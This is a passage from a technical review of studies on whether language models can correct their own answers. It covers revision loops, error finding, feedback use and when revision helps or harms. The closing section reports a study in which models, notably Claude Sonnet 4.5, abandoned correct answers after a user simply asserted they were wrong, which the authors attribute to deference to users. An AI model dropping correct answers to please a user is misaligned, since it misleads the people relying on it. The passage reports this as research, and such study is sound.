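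Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same limit and test it on eight models and eight datasets. They used the rates measured in one round to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. They also gave Llama3-8B sets of starting answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent correct, and its accuracy converged on the same value each time.

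In their special case of a perfect checker, which stops the loop as soon as an answer is right, the harm rate is zero. Accuracy after $t$ rounds is then

$$1-(1-r)^t(1-a)$$

With the same recovery rate of 0.40 and a 50 percent start, accuracy reaches 96.1 percent after five rounds instead of 86.9, and approaches 100 with further rounds.

Recovery rates aren't generally constant, because some errors are easier to repair than others. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, of which 50 are slips that it repairs 80 percent of the time and 50 come from a misunderstanding that it never repairs. The first round fixes 40 of the 100, or 40 percent. That leaves ten slips and all 50 misunderstandings, so the second round fixes eight of 60, or 13 percent. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which had GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repair their own programs, reports that recovery depends overwhelmingly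 on the task.

Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates for Llama3-8B over several rounds. Their set-up helps keep the rates steady because the model sees only the original question and its latest answer, so every round uses the same kind of prompt. A loop that keeps the whole history changes the prompt each time. Rates also differ between models, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and the ones it still makes may be harder to find. The limit is therefore a reasonable guide to whether one more round will help, but using it to predict the result of ten more rounds is risky.

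### Gains that disappeared without the answer key

Madaan and colleagues reported in 2023 that Self-Refine improved results on seven tasks by about 20 points on average. These are some of their figures for GPT-4:

| Task | Single-shot answer | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue responses | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Writing text that includes 20 to 30 given concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
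| Making programs faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The dialogue figures are shares of comparisons won, so they add up to 100, and two equally good sets of responses would score 50 each. The gap of 49.2 points therefore isn't comparable with a gain in accuracy, but it does show a clear preference for the refined responses. The extra drafts don't fully explain this, because when ChatGPT generated four unrefined responses, human judges still preferred the refined one to all four.

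In mathematics, 94 percent of ChatGPT's feedback on its own answers was that everything looked good, which keeps both the recovery rate and the harm rate close to zero. Gains rose above 5 points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong.

Other papers had reported much larger gains on reasoning questions. Huang and colleagues traced these to the same outside help that Yao and colleagues' refinement baseline had on the number puzzles: the loop ended as soon as the answer was correct. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiments with and without this help, they got these accuracies, in percent:

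| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revision that stops at the correct answer | Two rounds of revision without that signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Using the correct answer to decide whether the model should continue sets the harm rate to zero, as in the perfect-checker formula, so accuracy cannot fall. CommonSenseQA is multiple-choice, so each signal to continue also rules out an option. Without that signal, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell by more than 30 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions per benchmark, so its 2-point loss on CommonSenseQA represents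 four fewer correct answers.

Huang and colleagues tried three differently worded critique prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K. Accuracy fell with all three, from 91.5 percent to between 88.0 and 91.0 percent.

Huang and colleagues also found a simpler explanation for one of Self-Refine's gains. In the task with 20 to 30 concepts, the first prompt did not clearly require the model to use all of them, but the critique pointed out the missing ones, and ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44.0 to 67.0 percent. When they put the requirement in the first prompt instead, a single attempt covered 81.8 percent. Adding Self-Refine to that attempt used seven calls and lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

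Copies of GPT-3.5 that read and criticised one another's solutions scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K after producing nine responses in total. A majority vote over the same number of independent responses scored 88.2 percent.

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and explained much of the disagreement by separating three claims. The first is that a model can improve its best first answer by itself, the second is that it can do so with outside information, and the third is that the final result beats other methods. Each claim needs a different experiment. A loop that uses the correct answer to decide when to stop supports none of them, because that answer isn't available in practice. A loop that searches the web only during revision can support the third claim but not the second, since the model could have searched before its first answer.

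By these standards, they found no reliable evidence that a prompted model could improve its own answers on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as questions whose answer is a list of items that the model can check one at a time. Revision also worked with reliable external feedback or after large-scale training in correction. Many papers had not compared revision with strong alternatives, so it was often unclear whether it was the best use of the extra model calls.

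### Where an answer is easy to check

Those results came from models of 2023 and early 2024. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on tasks where they thought reviewing an answer might improve it. The task with the easiest answers to check was Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the clauses one by one.

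They compared this with BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after one revision. "Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview for the first two benchmarks and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the exam.

| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
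|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Every model gained on satisfiability, four of them by 14 to 30 points. Most also gained elsewhere, but by less, and two lost slightly on the multiple-choice part of BBEH. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy each of the 23 BBEH sub-tasks is to check and how much reasoning it takes. The average gain correlated with both ratings, at 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Scores rose by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles and fell by 4.3 on film recommendations,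 which need little reasoning and are hard to check. The 23 sub-tasks had only about 900 questions in total, so the individual figures are noisy.

Stav and colleagues give repairs and damage as shares of all questions, so the harm rate is the damage divided by the share of first answers that were right. On satisfiability, Mistral spoiled about 6 percent of its right answers, and every other model spoiled less than 1 percent. On the exam, Claude Haiku started with 11.0 percent of all questions right and spoiled 8.5 percent of the total, so it lost 77 percent of its right answers. It still gained 2.5 points overall because it had many more wrong answers and repaired 12 percent of them. Its revised answer was therefore right 23 percent of the time when the first had been right, and 12 percent of the time when the first had been wrong. Those two rates would have been the same if the revision had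 ignored the first answer and the questions had been equally hard. Haiku's revision on this exam therefore looks more like another guess than a correction.

Self-critique gave mixed results in Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku replaced its clue in 98.7 percent of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved. A model that changes nearly every answer when asked to reconsider probably isn't judging its first choice, so a revision rate this high is a good reason to rewrite the prompt.

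Stav and colleagues compared revision, which took two or three calls, with a single call, so their experiments had no baseline of equal compute. They didn't test voting, best-of-N or a longer first attempt. For satisfiability, a short program can check an assignment perfectly, so the obvious alternative is to sample answers until one passes.

Some of the gain may also come from differences in the prompts' instructions. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts contained no new facts or requirements. But the satisfiability revision prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one, while the first prompt only asked it to analyse the formula. For open BBEH answers, the first prompt gave the model the role of a short-answer engine, while the revision prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. Moving the revision prompts' instructions into the first prompts, as Huang and colleagues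 did with the missing concepts, would show how much of the gain requires revision.

### Harm inside a net gain

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, compared individual answers before and after one revision in 29 open-weight models. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (judging whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

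Some changes were very large. Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1 to 83.7 percent on Corr2Cause, while Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4 to 30.5 percent on BoolQ. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on yes-or-no questions, so confusion alone can't explain Devstral's fall. It may have switched its answers systematically, or written answers that the program couldn't read, which Zhang counts as wrong.

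| Model and test | Initial accuracy (%) | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Recovery rate (%) | Harm rate (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 381 | 44 | 35.0 | 19.1 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 130 | 44 | 48.1 | 4.2 | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 96 | 40 | 20.7 | 1.4 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 122 | 159 | 35.0 | 5.4 | −1.1 |

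When revising their answers on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model each changed 44 correct answers to wrong ones. That was one in 24 of the DeepSeek model's correct answers but nearly one in five of Llama's, even though Llama's overall accuracy rose by 25 points. Llama-3.1-70B fixed the same share of its errors on BoolQ as the 8B model did on GSM8K, and it made a much smaller share of its correct answers wrong. It still lost accuracy because it started at 89.3 percent, and at those rates revision lowers any accuracy that starts above 86.5 percent.

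Revision can also spoil correct answers when overall accuracy stays the same. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, applied Self-Refine to several models on the Game of 24. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 86.7 percent of the puzzles both before and after revision, but it had corrected its answers to 11.2 percent of them and spoiled its answers to another 11.2 percent. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 84.7 to 52.0 percent, while GPT-4o rose from only 17.3 to 33.7 percent.

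R1's result qualifies the conclusion drawn from satisfiability, since it is easy to check whether an expression makes 24. Ease of checking helps only if the model checks its answer and relies on the result. More generally, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark of correction methods, finds that these methods add little to reasoning models' performance and take a lot of time. It also finds that plain chain of thought is competitive with them in accuracy and efficiency.

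### Did the first attempt get to reason?

Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4 to 43.0 percent is the largest gain Zhang reports on GSM8K, but the starting figure is suspiciously low. In Pushkin and colleagues' tests, the same model scored 67.3 percent without a reasoning prompt and 81.4 percent with one. Qwen2.5 7B, which starts at 21.7 percent in Zhang's tests, scored 88.6 percent in theirs without a reasoning prompt. Even Llama-2-70B, a much older model, scored 62.0 percent with its first answers in the sample that Huang and colleagues used.

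The low starting scores in Zhang's results probably reflect first attempts with little or no room for working, and perhaps also answers that were cut short or hard to read. Some of the prompts asked directly for a final answer, and one documented run capped the output at 256 tokens. Most ordinary chat models started below 50 percent on GSM8K, but models that write out a long chain of thought did far better, with Phi-4-reasoning at 95.5 percent.

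It is less clear that reasoning produced the rise. Zhang's cautious prompt for arithmetic told the model to keep its previous answer unless it found a definite contradiction, and to write only KEEP or CHANGE with a final answer. If Llama obeyed, its second attempt contained no written reasoning either. But it may not have obeyed, since *S$^2$R* (2025) reports that models asked to verify an answer tend to solve the problem again, even when told not to. Seeing a candidate answer may also have helped, or the stricter format may have made more answers readable.

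The recovery and harm rates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because a fresh attempt made without the first answer would also turn some wrong answers right and some right ones wrong. A better test would compare the revision with a second, independent attempt using the same prompt and token limit. If the revision is better, seeing the earlier answer helped. Another run should let the model reason before its first answer and then revise. If revision also improves that answer, that is much better evidence of correction.

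As it stands, most of Llama's gain looks like a partial recovery from a handicap, so it is poor evidence that the model can correct an answer it has properly worked out. Even after revision, Llama got about half the score that Pushkin and colleagues got from one attempt with reasoning.

The same doubt applies to newer methods. Wan and colleagues propose that the model write a structured description of the task, with its variables and constraints, and then solve it again, instead of criticising its answer. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the Game of 24 from 38.8 to 87.8 percent, while Self-Refine lowered it to 25.5 percent. The description is clearly useful, but the natural comparison would be with a model that writes it before its first attempt.

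### Deciding when to revise

The simplest policies are to keep every first answer or to accept every revision. A trial on questions with known answers shows which is better on average, but the formula also gives a rule for individual questions. Suppose the program has an estimate $p$ of the chance that the first answer is right, and spoiling a right answer is $\lambda$ times as bad as leaving a wrong one unrepaired. Ignoring the cost of the call, revision is worthwhile when

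$$(1-p)\,r>\lambda\,p\,h,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{r}{r+\lambda h}$$

With the earlier rates of 0.40 and 0.05 and $\lambda=1$, the program should revise any answer that is less than 89 percent likely to be right. If a spoiled answer is five times as bad ($\lambda=5$), the threshold falls to 62 percent. The rule depends on the rates being the same for confident and doubtful answers, which should be tested in a trial.

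Zhang trained small statistical models, called gates, to decide whether to revise an answer. The gates used signals available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence, the length of the response and whether its format was valid. Skipping a revision at this point saves the computation needed to generate it. A program that compares both answers before choosing one has more evidence, but only after the model has done that computation.

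| Model and test | Keep first answer (%) | Always revise (%) | Gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

With the gate, revision improved Qwen2.5-7B's answers instead of making them worse. For Llama, the gate added only 0.6 points to the gain from revision alone, so comparing the gated results only with the first answers would have credited the gate with gains that came from revision. In the last two rows, the gate blocked many useful repairs. Zhang also picked one policy for each model and test, and in 10 of the 82 cases the chosen policy scored below the first answers. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questions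 it wasn't trained on. The gates also need labelled examples for training.

A safeguard that takes less compute is to keep the old answer unless the model clearly states a replacement. In a separate check of GSM8K runs, Qwen2.5-32B failed to write a usable change 664 times. Scoring its proposed replacements directly gave 0 percent accuracy, but keeping the old answer by default gave 37.1 percent, close to the initial 37.9 percent. This rule can also make a revision loop look safe when it does little to improve answers. Olmo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision because the program kept the old answer in every case where the rule applied, 432 times by default.

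The wording of the instruction to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers on BoolQ with five instructions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. Average accuracy fell with all five. It fell least with a neutral instruction to double-check, while encouraging models to switch added more errors than corrections. *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* had more success with a prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify its answer before revising. The rate at which the model introduced errors fell from 2 percent to zero, and a 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. A substantial gain would require the model to correct more of its wrong answers.

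The program can also collect several verdicts before it revises an answer. Suppose the model rejects a right answer 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 60 percent of the time, and the program collects nine independent verdicts on each answer.

| Revise if the answer is rejected by | Right answers sent for revision (%) | Wrong answers sent for revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verdict | 86.6 | 99.97 |
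| Most verdicts | 2.0 | 73.3 |
| All nine verdicts | Almost 0 | 1.0 |

A majority rule looks excellent here only because the verdicts are independent, and repeated verdicts from one model rarely are. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tests rules that reject an answer when any, a majority or all of the verdicts are against it, with nine sampled responses per round. It reports that correction guided by the model's own verdicts mostly breaks more answers than it fixes as the rounds go on.

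All these policies depend on estimates of $r$ and $h$, and $r$ is hard to measure for accurate models because they give few wrong answers. With 200 test questions and an initial accuracy of 90 percent, the harm rate is estimated from 180 right answers but the recovery rate from only 20 wrong ones. If the true rates are 5 and 40 percent, the standard errors are about 1.6 and 11 points, so the estimated break-even point could easily be on either side of the model's actual accuracy. With 1,000 questions, there would be about 100 wrong answers, and the standard error of the recovery rate would fall to about 5 points.

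## Finding out why a revision fails

A low recovery rate can have several causes. The model may have missed the fault, found it but failed to repair it, or gone back to an approach that had already failed. A high harm rate is a separate problem. These failures need different remedies, so it is worth keeping every draft and critique and running extra tests on questions with known answers to tell them apart.

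| Failure | What the records show | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The model missed the fault | A wrong answer, then a critique that reports no error or objects to something else | Name the fault and ask for the revision again. If the answer comes out right, finding was the problem. |
| The model found the fault but couldn't repair it | A critique that names the real fault, then another wrong answer | Supply a correct critique. If the answer is still wrong, finding wasn't the only problem. |
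| The model didn't try another approach | Drafts that share a method, wording or final answer, often with less reasoning each time | Run the same number of fresh attempts without showing the earlier answers. |
| The model gave up a correct answer | A right first answer and a wrong last one | Ask the question again in a new conversation and compare how often the answer changes. |

The records alone aren't enough, because a model can name one fault and change something else, or repair a fault that it never mentioned.

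### Finding the fault

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested separately whether language models can find mistakes in reasoning and whether they can fix them. The models were poor at finding logical mistakes, even clear-cut ones. Their results improved on all five tasks when they were told where each mistake was and redid the reasoning from there, so the main obstacle was finding the mistakes.

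A model might miss a mistake because it can't solve the problem. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tests this by showing models the correct solution while they look for the error in a student's work. The models still miss errors, so being unable to solve the problem isn't the only reason they fail.

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to essays and legal questions. Its 1,000 problems cover 11 fields and come from sources that include South Korean university exams and the California bar exam. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. GPT-4.1 grades the response, which passes only if it satisfies every item. Lee and colleagues tested 34 models over five turns, with a first answer and up to four revisions.

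In some runs, the model got no help and decided for itself when to stop. In others, it saw the whole checklist but had to work out which items it had missed. In guided runs, it was told after every turn which items it had missed. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed.

| Model | Help given | First answer | Second turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
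| Llama-3.1-70B | Whole checklist | 4.7 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Missed items | 4.7 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Whole checklist | 29.5 | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Missed items | 29.5 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Missed items | 18.7 | 81.7 | 98.4 |

Without help, no model in the main results gained more than 2.6 points over the five turns. On the second turn, the whole checklist helped Gemini nearly as much as the list of missed items, and it helped Llama slightly more than that list did. At that stage, the models mainly lacked a description of what a good answer should contain. The list of missed items helped more on later turns, when the guided runs kept giving the models new verdicts on their answers. When Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half of the items,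 models dealt well with those items but still struggled with the rest.

Claude's 98.4 percent needs careful interpretation because the feedback came from the same checklist and grader that produced the score. The feedback therefore showed the model exactly what the grader would check next. Models also wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a checklist item may reveal part of the answer. A second checklist, hidden from the model, would show whether the answers had improved in other ways. Another useful control would be to put the checklist in the first prompt, as Huang and colleagues did with the missing concepts.

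The strict pass mark also hides partial improvement, because a response with two omissions still fails if a revision repairs only one. A response that satisfies each of ten items 89 percent of the time, independently, passes only 31 percent of the time. Unaided revision also helped in some cases. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested newer models with several levels of help. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant four kinds of faults in answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions. One kind removed an essential detail. For example, a command to delete inactive users from a database became a command to delete every user. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers. The table gives the percentage of faults each model repaired.

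| What the prompt revealed | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| That there was a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem was | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Gemini gained about 3 points at each step. Qwen's largest gain, 15 points, came when the hint explained how to fix the problem that the previous hint had described, so it had more trouble with repairs. The two middle rows come from a smaller sample of 400 questions, so small differences may be noise.

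Figures like these can split a recovery rate into two parts. If a model finds a share $f$ of the faults and repairs a share $g$ of those it finds, its recovery rate is

$$r=fg,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{r}{g}$$

Telling the model what the problem is gives an estimate of $g$. This puts $f$ at 0.863/0.928 ≈ 0.93 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B. These estimates of $f$ are too high if the faults a model finds by itself are also easier to repair.

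The same calculation gives a very different result for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RefineBench. Its first revision gained 1.2 points without help and 46.9 points with a list of missed items, which makes $f$ about 0.03. The models, tasks and scoring rules all differ, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. Another likely reason for the gap is that RefineBench tests models on their own faults.

### Planted errors and a model's own

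*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of error. The researchers inserted a false step, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four small reasoning models and let them continue. Three were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, meaning smaller models trained on its output. On grade-school problems, these three carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases. They corrected the mistake openly in less than 6 percent.

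Memory of published answers doesn't seem to explain this, because the same thing happened on new problems that Phan and colleagues wrote for the purpose. It persisted when they hid the question and left the model with only the corrupted reasoning. A log of written critiques would omit nearly all of these corrections.

In ordinary runs on GSM8K, the four models' own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 4 to 18 percent of problems, and the final answer was right in only about 5 to 11 percent of those cases. A planted mistake is often one the model wouldn't have made, so it stands out. When the model's own mistake comes from misunderstanding the problem, it probably still misunderstands the problem when it checks. Testing a critic on planted mistakes therefore tends to overstate its ability, and a sample of the model's own wrong answers is a better test.

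Phan and colleagues also averaged each model's internal activations over runs in which it silently recovered from a planted error, then subtracted the average for ordinary runs. They call the difference a critique vector. When they translated it into words, the top results included "Wait", "Nope" and "Actually". Adding the vector while a model generated text made the model better at finding errors, and subtracting the vector made it worse.

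The improvement was modest, at about 5 points on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. On Tyen and colleagues' dataset of reasoning mistakes, Qwen3-4B's detection rate rose from 52 to 56 percent. In some tests, Qwen3-4B also rejected more correct solutions. So these models normally left some of their ability to find errors unused, but using more of it could mean more false alarms. The method requires access to the model's internal activations, so it won't work with most commercial services.

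Finding a fault and judging a repair seem to draw on the same ability. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 205 planted faults that Gemini 3 Flash had repaired only when told how, and showed the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro each repaired answer next to the unrepaired one. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the repaired answer only 54.6 percent of the time. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of answers by Qwen3-8B, it chose correctly 87.7 percent of the time for faults it had repaired without help, and 72.2 percent for those where it had needed feedback.

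A model that scores these diagnostic tests may therefore miss repairs that the hints made possible. Telling the judge what the fault is and how to fix it works much better. With that information, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed well with human judges on the planted faults (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On real users' complaints, kappa was only 0.24, because a complaint often doesn't contain enough information to check the repair.

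### When a correct critique isn't enough

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much nearly ideal feedback models would use. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, if available, a full solution. A filter removed any mention of the final answer from the feedback. The model then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and their feedback in the prompt.

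Every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached if it had acted on all the sound feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points short of that accuracy on AIME 2024 and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini sort the remaining failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, by cause on four benchmarks. In 62.8 to 100 percent of these failures, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model had not incorporated it. Poor feedback accounted for at most 30.8 percent. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels 96 percent of the time. AIME supplied few failures to sort because it has only 30 problems.

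More detailed feedback raised accuracy substantially. Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3 percent on AIME with full feedback, about 27 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5 percent with full feedback and about 86 percent without it. GPQA questions have four options, so a program that crossed off each rejected option would reach 100 percent by its fourth attempt. On multiple-choice questions, the models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out.

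Jiang and colleagues ruled out several explanations for why models fail to use feedback. Models were no worse at using it when they had assigned high probabilities to their first answer, when the question concerned a well-known subject, or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions can't be the whole cause.

They call the problem "resistance", but that word covers at least two failures. A model may ignore a correction, or it may try to follow it and be unable to do the work. The second seems likely in one of their tasks, multiplying five-digit numbers as if they were written in base 16, where no model got above 20 percent after ten rounds. To tell these failures apart, you can write out the corrected step and have the model continue from it. If the answer is then right, the model could do the rest of the problem but had failed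 to turn the advice into a correct step. If the answer is still wrong, the task is probably too hard for the model, and better critiques won't help much.

Tests like these also help explain why models did so well with feedback on RefineBench. If an essay omits a point, a capable model can easily add a paragraph once the feedback identifies what is missing. On a competition problem, the model may still have most of the problem to solve even when the feedback describes the error exactly.

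Raising the temperature each round barely improved the results. It worked better to draw 25 new answers, discard any that the feedback had already rejected, and pick one of the rest at random. The models still fell short of their target accuracy, and this method works only if there is a way to identify wrong answers. But the improvement suggests that the models resisted feedback partly because they kept repeating rejected answers.

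### Returning to the same approach

In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared independent attempts with the same number of successive ones in a revision loop, using Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics and programming. The independent attempts did better, even though each new answer in a revision loop can build on the earlier ones. The researchers tested three explanations.

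One possible explanation for the gap was that the independent attempts benefited from a method of choosing among them, such as a majority vote, while the loop returned its last answer. Gu and colleagues applied the same methods to the loop's answers. On programming, this narrowed the gap, partly because some loops had produced a correct program and then broken it. But it didn't close the gap, and neither did choosing with a perfect verifier, which sometimes widened it. Accuracy with a perfect verifier is pass@N, so the loops must have produced a right answer for fewer questions than the independent attempts did.

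Another possibility was that the earlier answers made the prompt too long. To test this, the researchers put irrelevant code in front of programming questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62.2 percent without the extra code and 63.2 percent with 32,000 tokens of it, so length alone did not lower the score.

The remaining explanation was that seeing an earlier answer keeps the model from trying anything else. One problem asked for the number of integer triples whose cubes sum to a multiple of $3^7$, with the answer given as a remainder. The correct answer was 735, but Qwen3-14B's seventh and eighth answers both gave 147, using the same false shortcut in nearly the same words. On another problem, three of Gemini 2.5 Pro's eight programs were identical, even though it received an error report after each failure.

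The models also reasoned less when the prompt included earlier answers. With up to eight earlier programs in the prompt, the average length of their reasoning fell below 2,000 tokens. Lee and colleagues found the same in DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning shrank by 69.7 percent after the first turn. On one probability problem, it changed approach several times in its first attempt, but by the third turn it was mostly confirming that its earlier solution was complete.

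A model that keeps giving the right answer will also repeat itself, so similar drafts don't prove there is a problem. Gu and colleagues found attention patterns typical of copying in Qwen3-14B whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. The result with the perfect verifier is better evidence, and it is easy to reproduce by comparing pass@8 for eight fresh attempts and eight successive ones on the same questions. If the fresh attempts solve questions that the successive ones never do, the earlier answers are probably making the later ones worse.

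In mathematics, "Please re-answer" worked better than asking the model to review its response, find problems and improve it. With the longer request, the Qwen3 models sometimes became less accurate as the loop went on. Showing the model only its latest answer also worked slightly better than showing it all its answers. On programming questions, the two requests worked about equally well.

Good feedback can help a model overcome this problem. Gu and colleagues gave the revision loop error reports from the hidden tests that decided whether a program was correct, which were more thorough than the tests most users have. With these reports, revision caught up with independent attempts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one.

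Asking for a different method may not be enough. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran loops of 12 turns on 50 difficult competition problems. By the last turn, Llama 3.1 8B was correct about 82 percent of the time when each prompt asked it to explain its steps in more detail, and at most 22 percent of the time when each prompt asked for an alternative method. The first figure is hard to believe for such a small model, especially as the average score for sound reasoning across all the prompts was only 3.72 out of 10. Still, these results give no reason to expect that asking for another method will produce a better one, whereas a fresh attempt at least removes the old answer from the model's context.

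### Giving up a correct answer

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" whether or not the answer was correct. The harm and recovery rates below are calculated from their counts of changed answers. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Initial accuracy | Harm, "Are you sure?" | Recovery, "Are you sure?" | Harm, "You are wrong!" | Recovery, "You are wrong!" |
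|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.5 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 71.0 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5 | 1.2 | 22.6 | 8.3 | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5 | 54.1 | 9.0 | 22.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 36.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 19.2 | 14.2 |

When the challenge changed from a question to a flat contradiction, Claude's harm rate (how often it abandoned right answers) rose tenfold, while its recovery rate (how often it corrected wrong ones) hardly changed. Saadat and Nemzer attribute this to a tendency to defer to users, which training on human preferences can encourage.

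GPT-5.2 doesn't fit that explanation so well, because the mild question did more damage than the contradiction, which is a reason to read the transcripts before settling on a cause. As with any revision, fresh attempts give a baseline. If 7 percent of right answers become wrong on a fresh attempt, a 7 percent harm rate after revision is no evidence of deference.

A model's stated confidence may reveal little about how it will respond to a challenge. Saadat and Nemzer scored confidence by adding the stated percentage when an answer was right and subtracting it when it was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro got the highest score, 13,795, which they take as a sign of good calibration. But Gemini had 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, so it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 percent confidence every time. Its score is no evidence that its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

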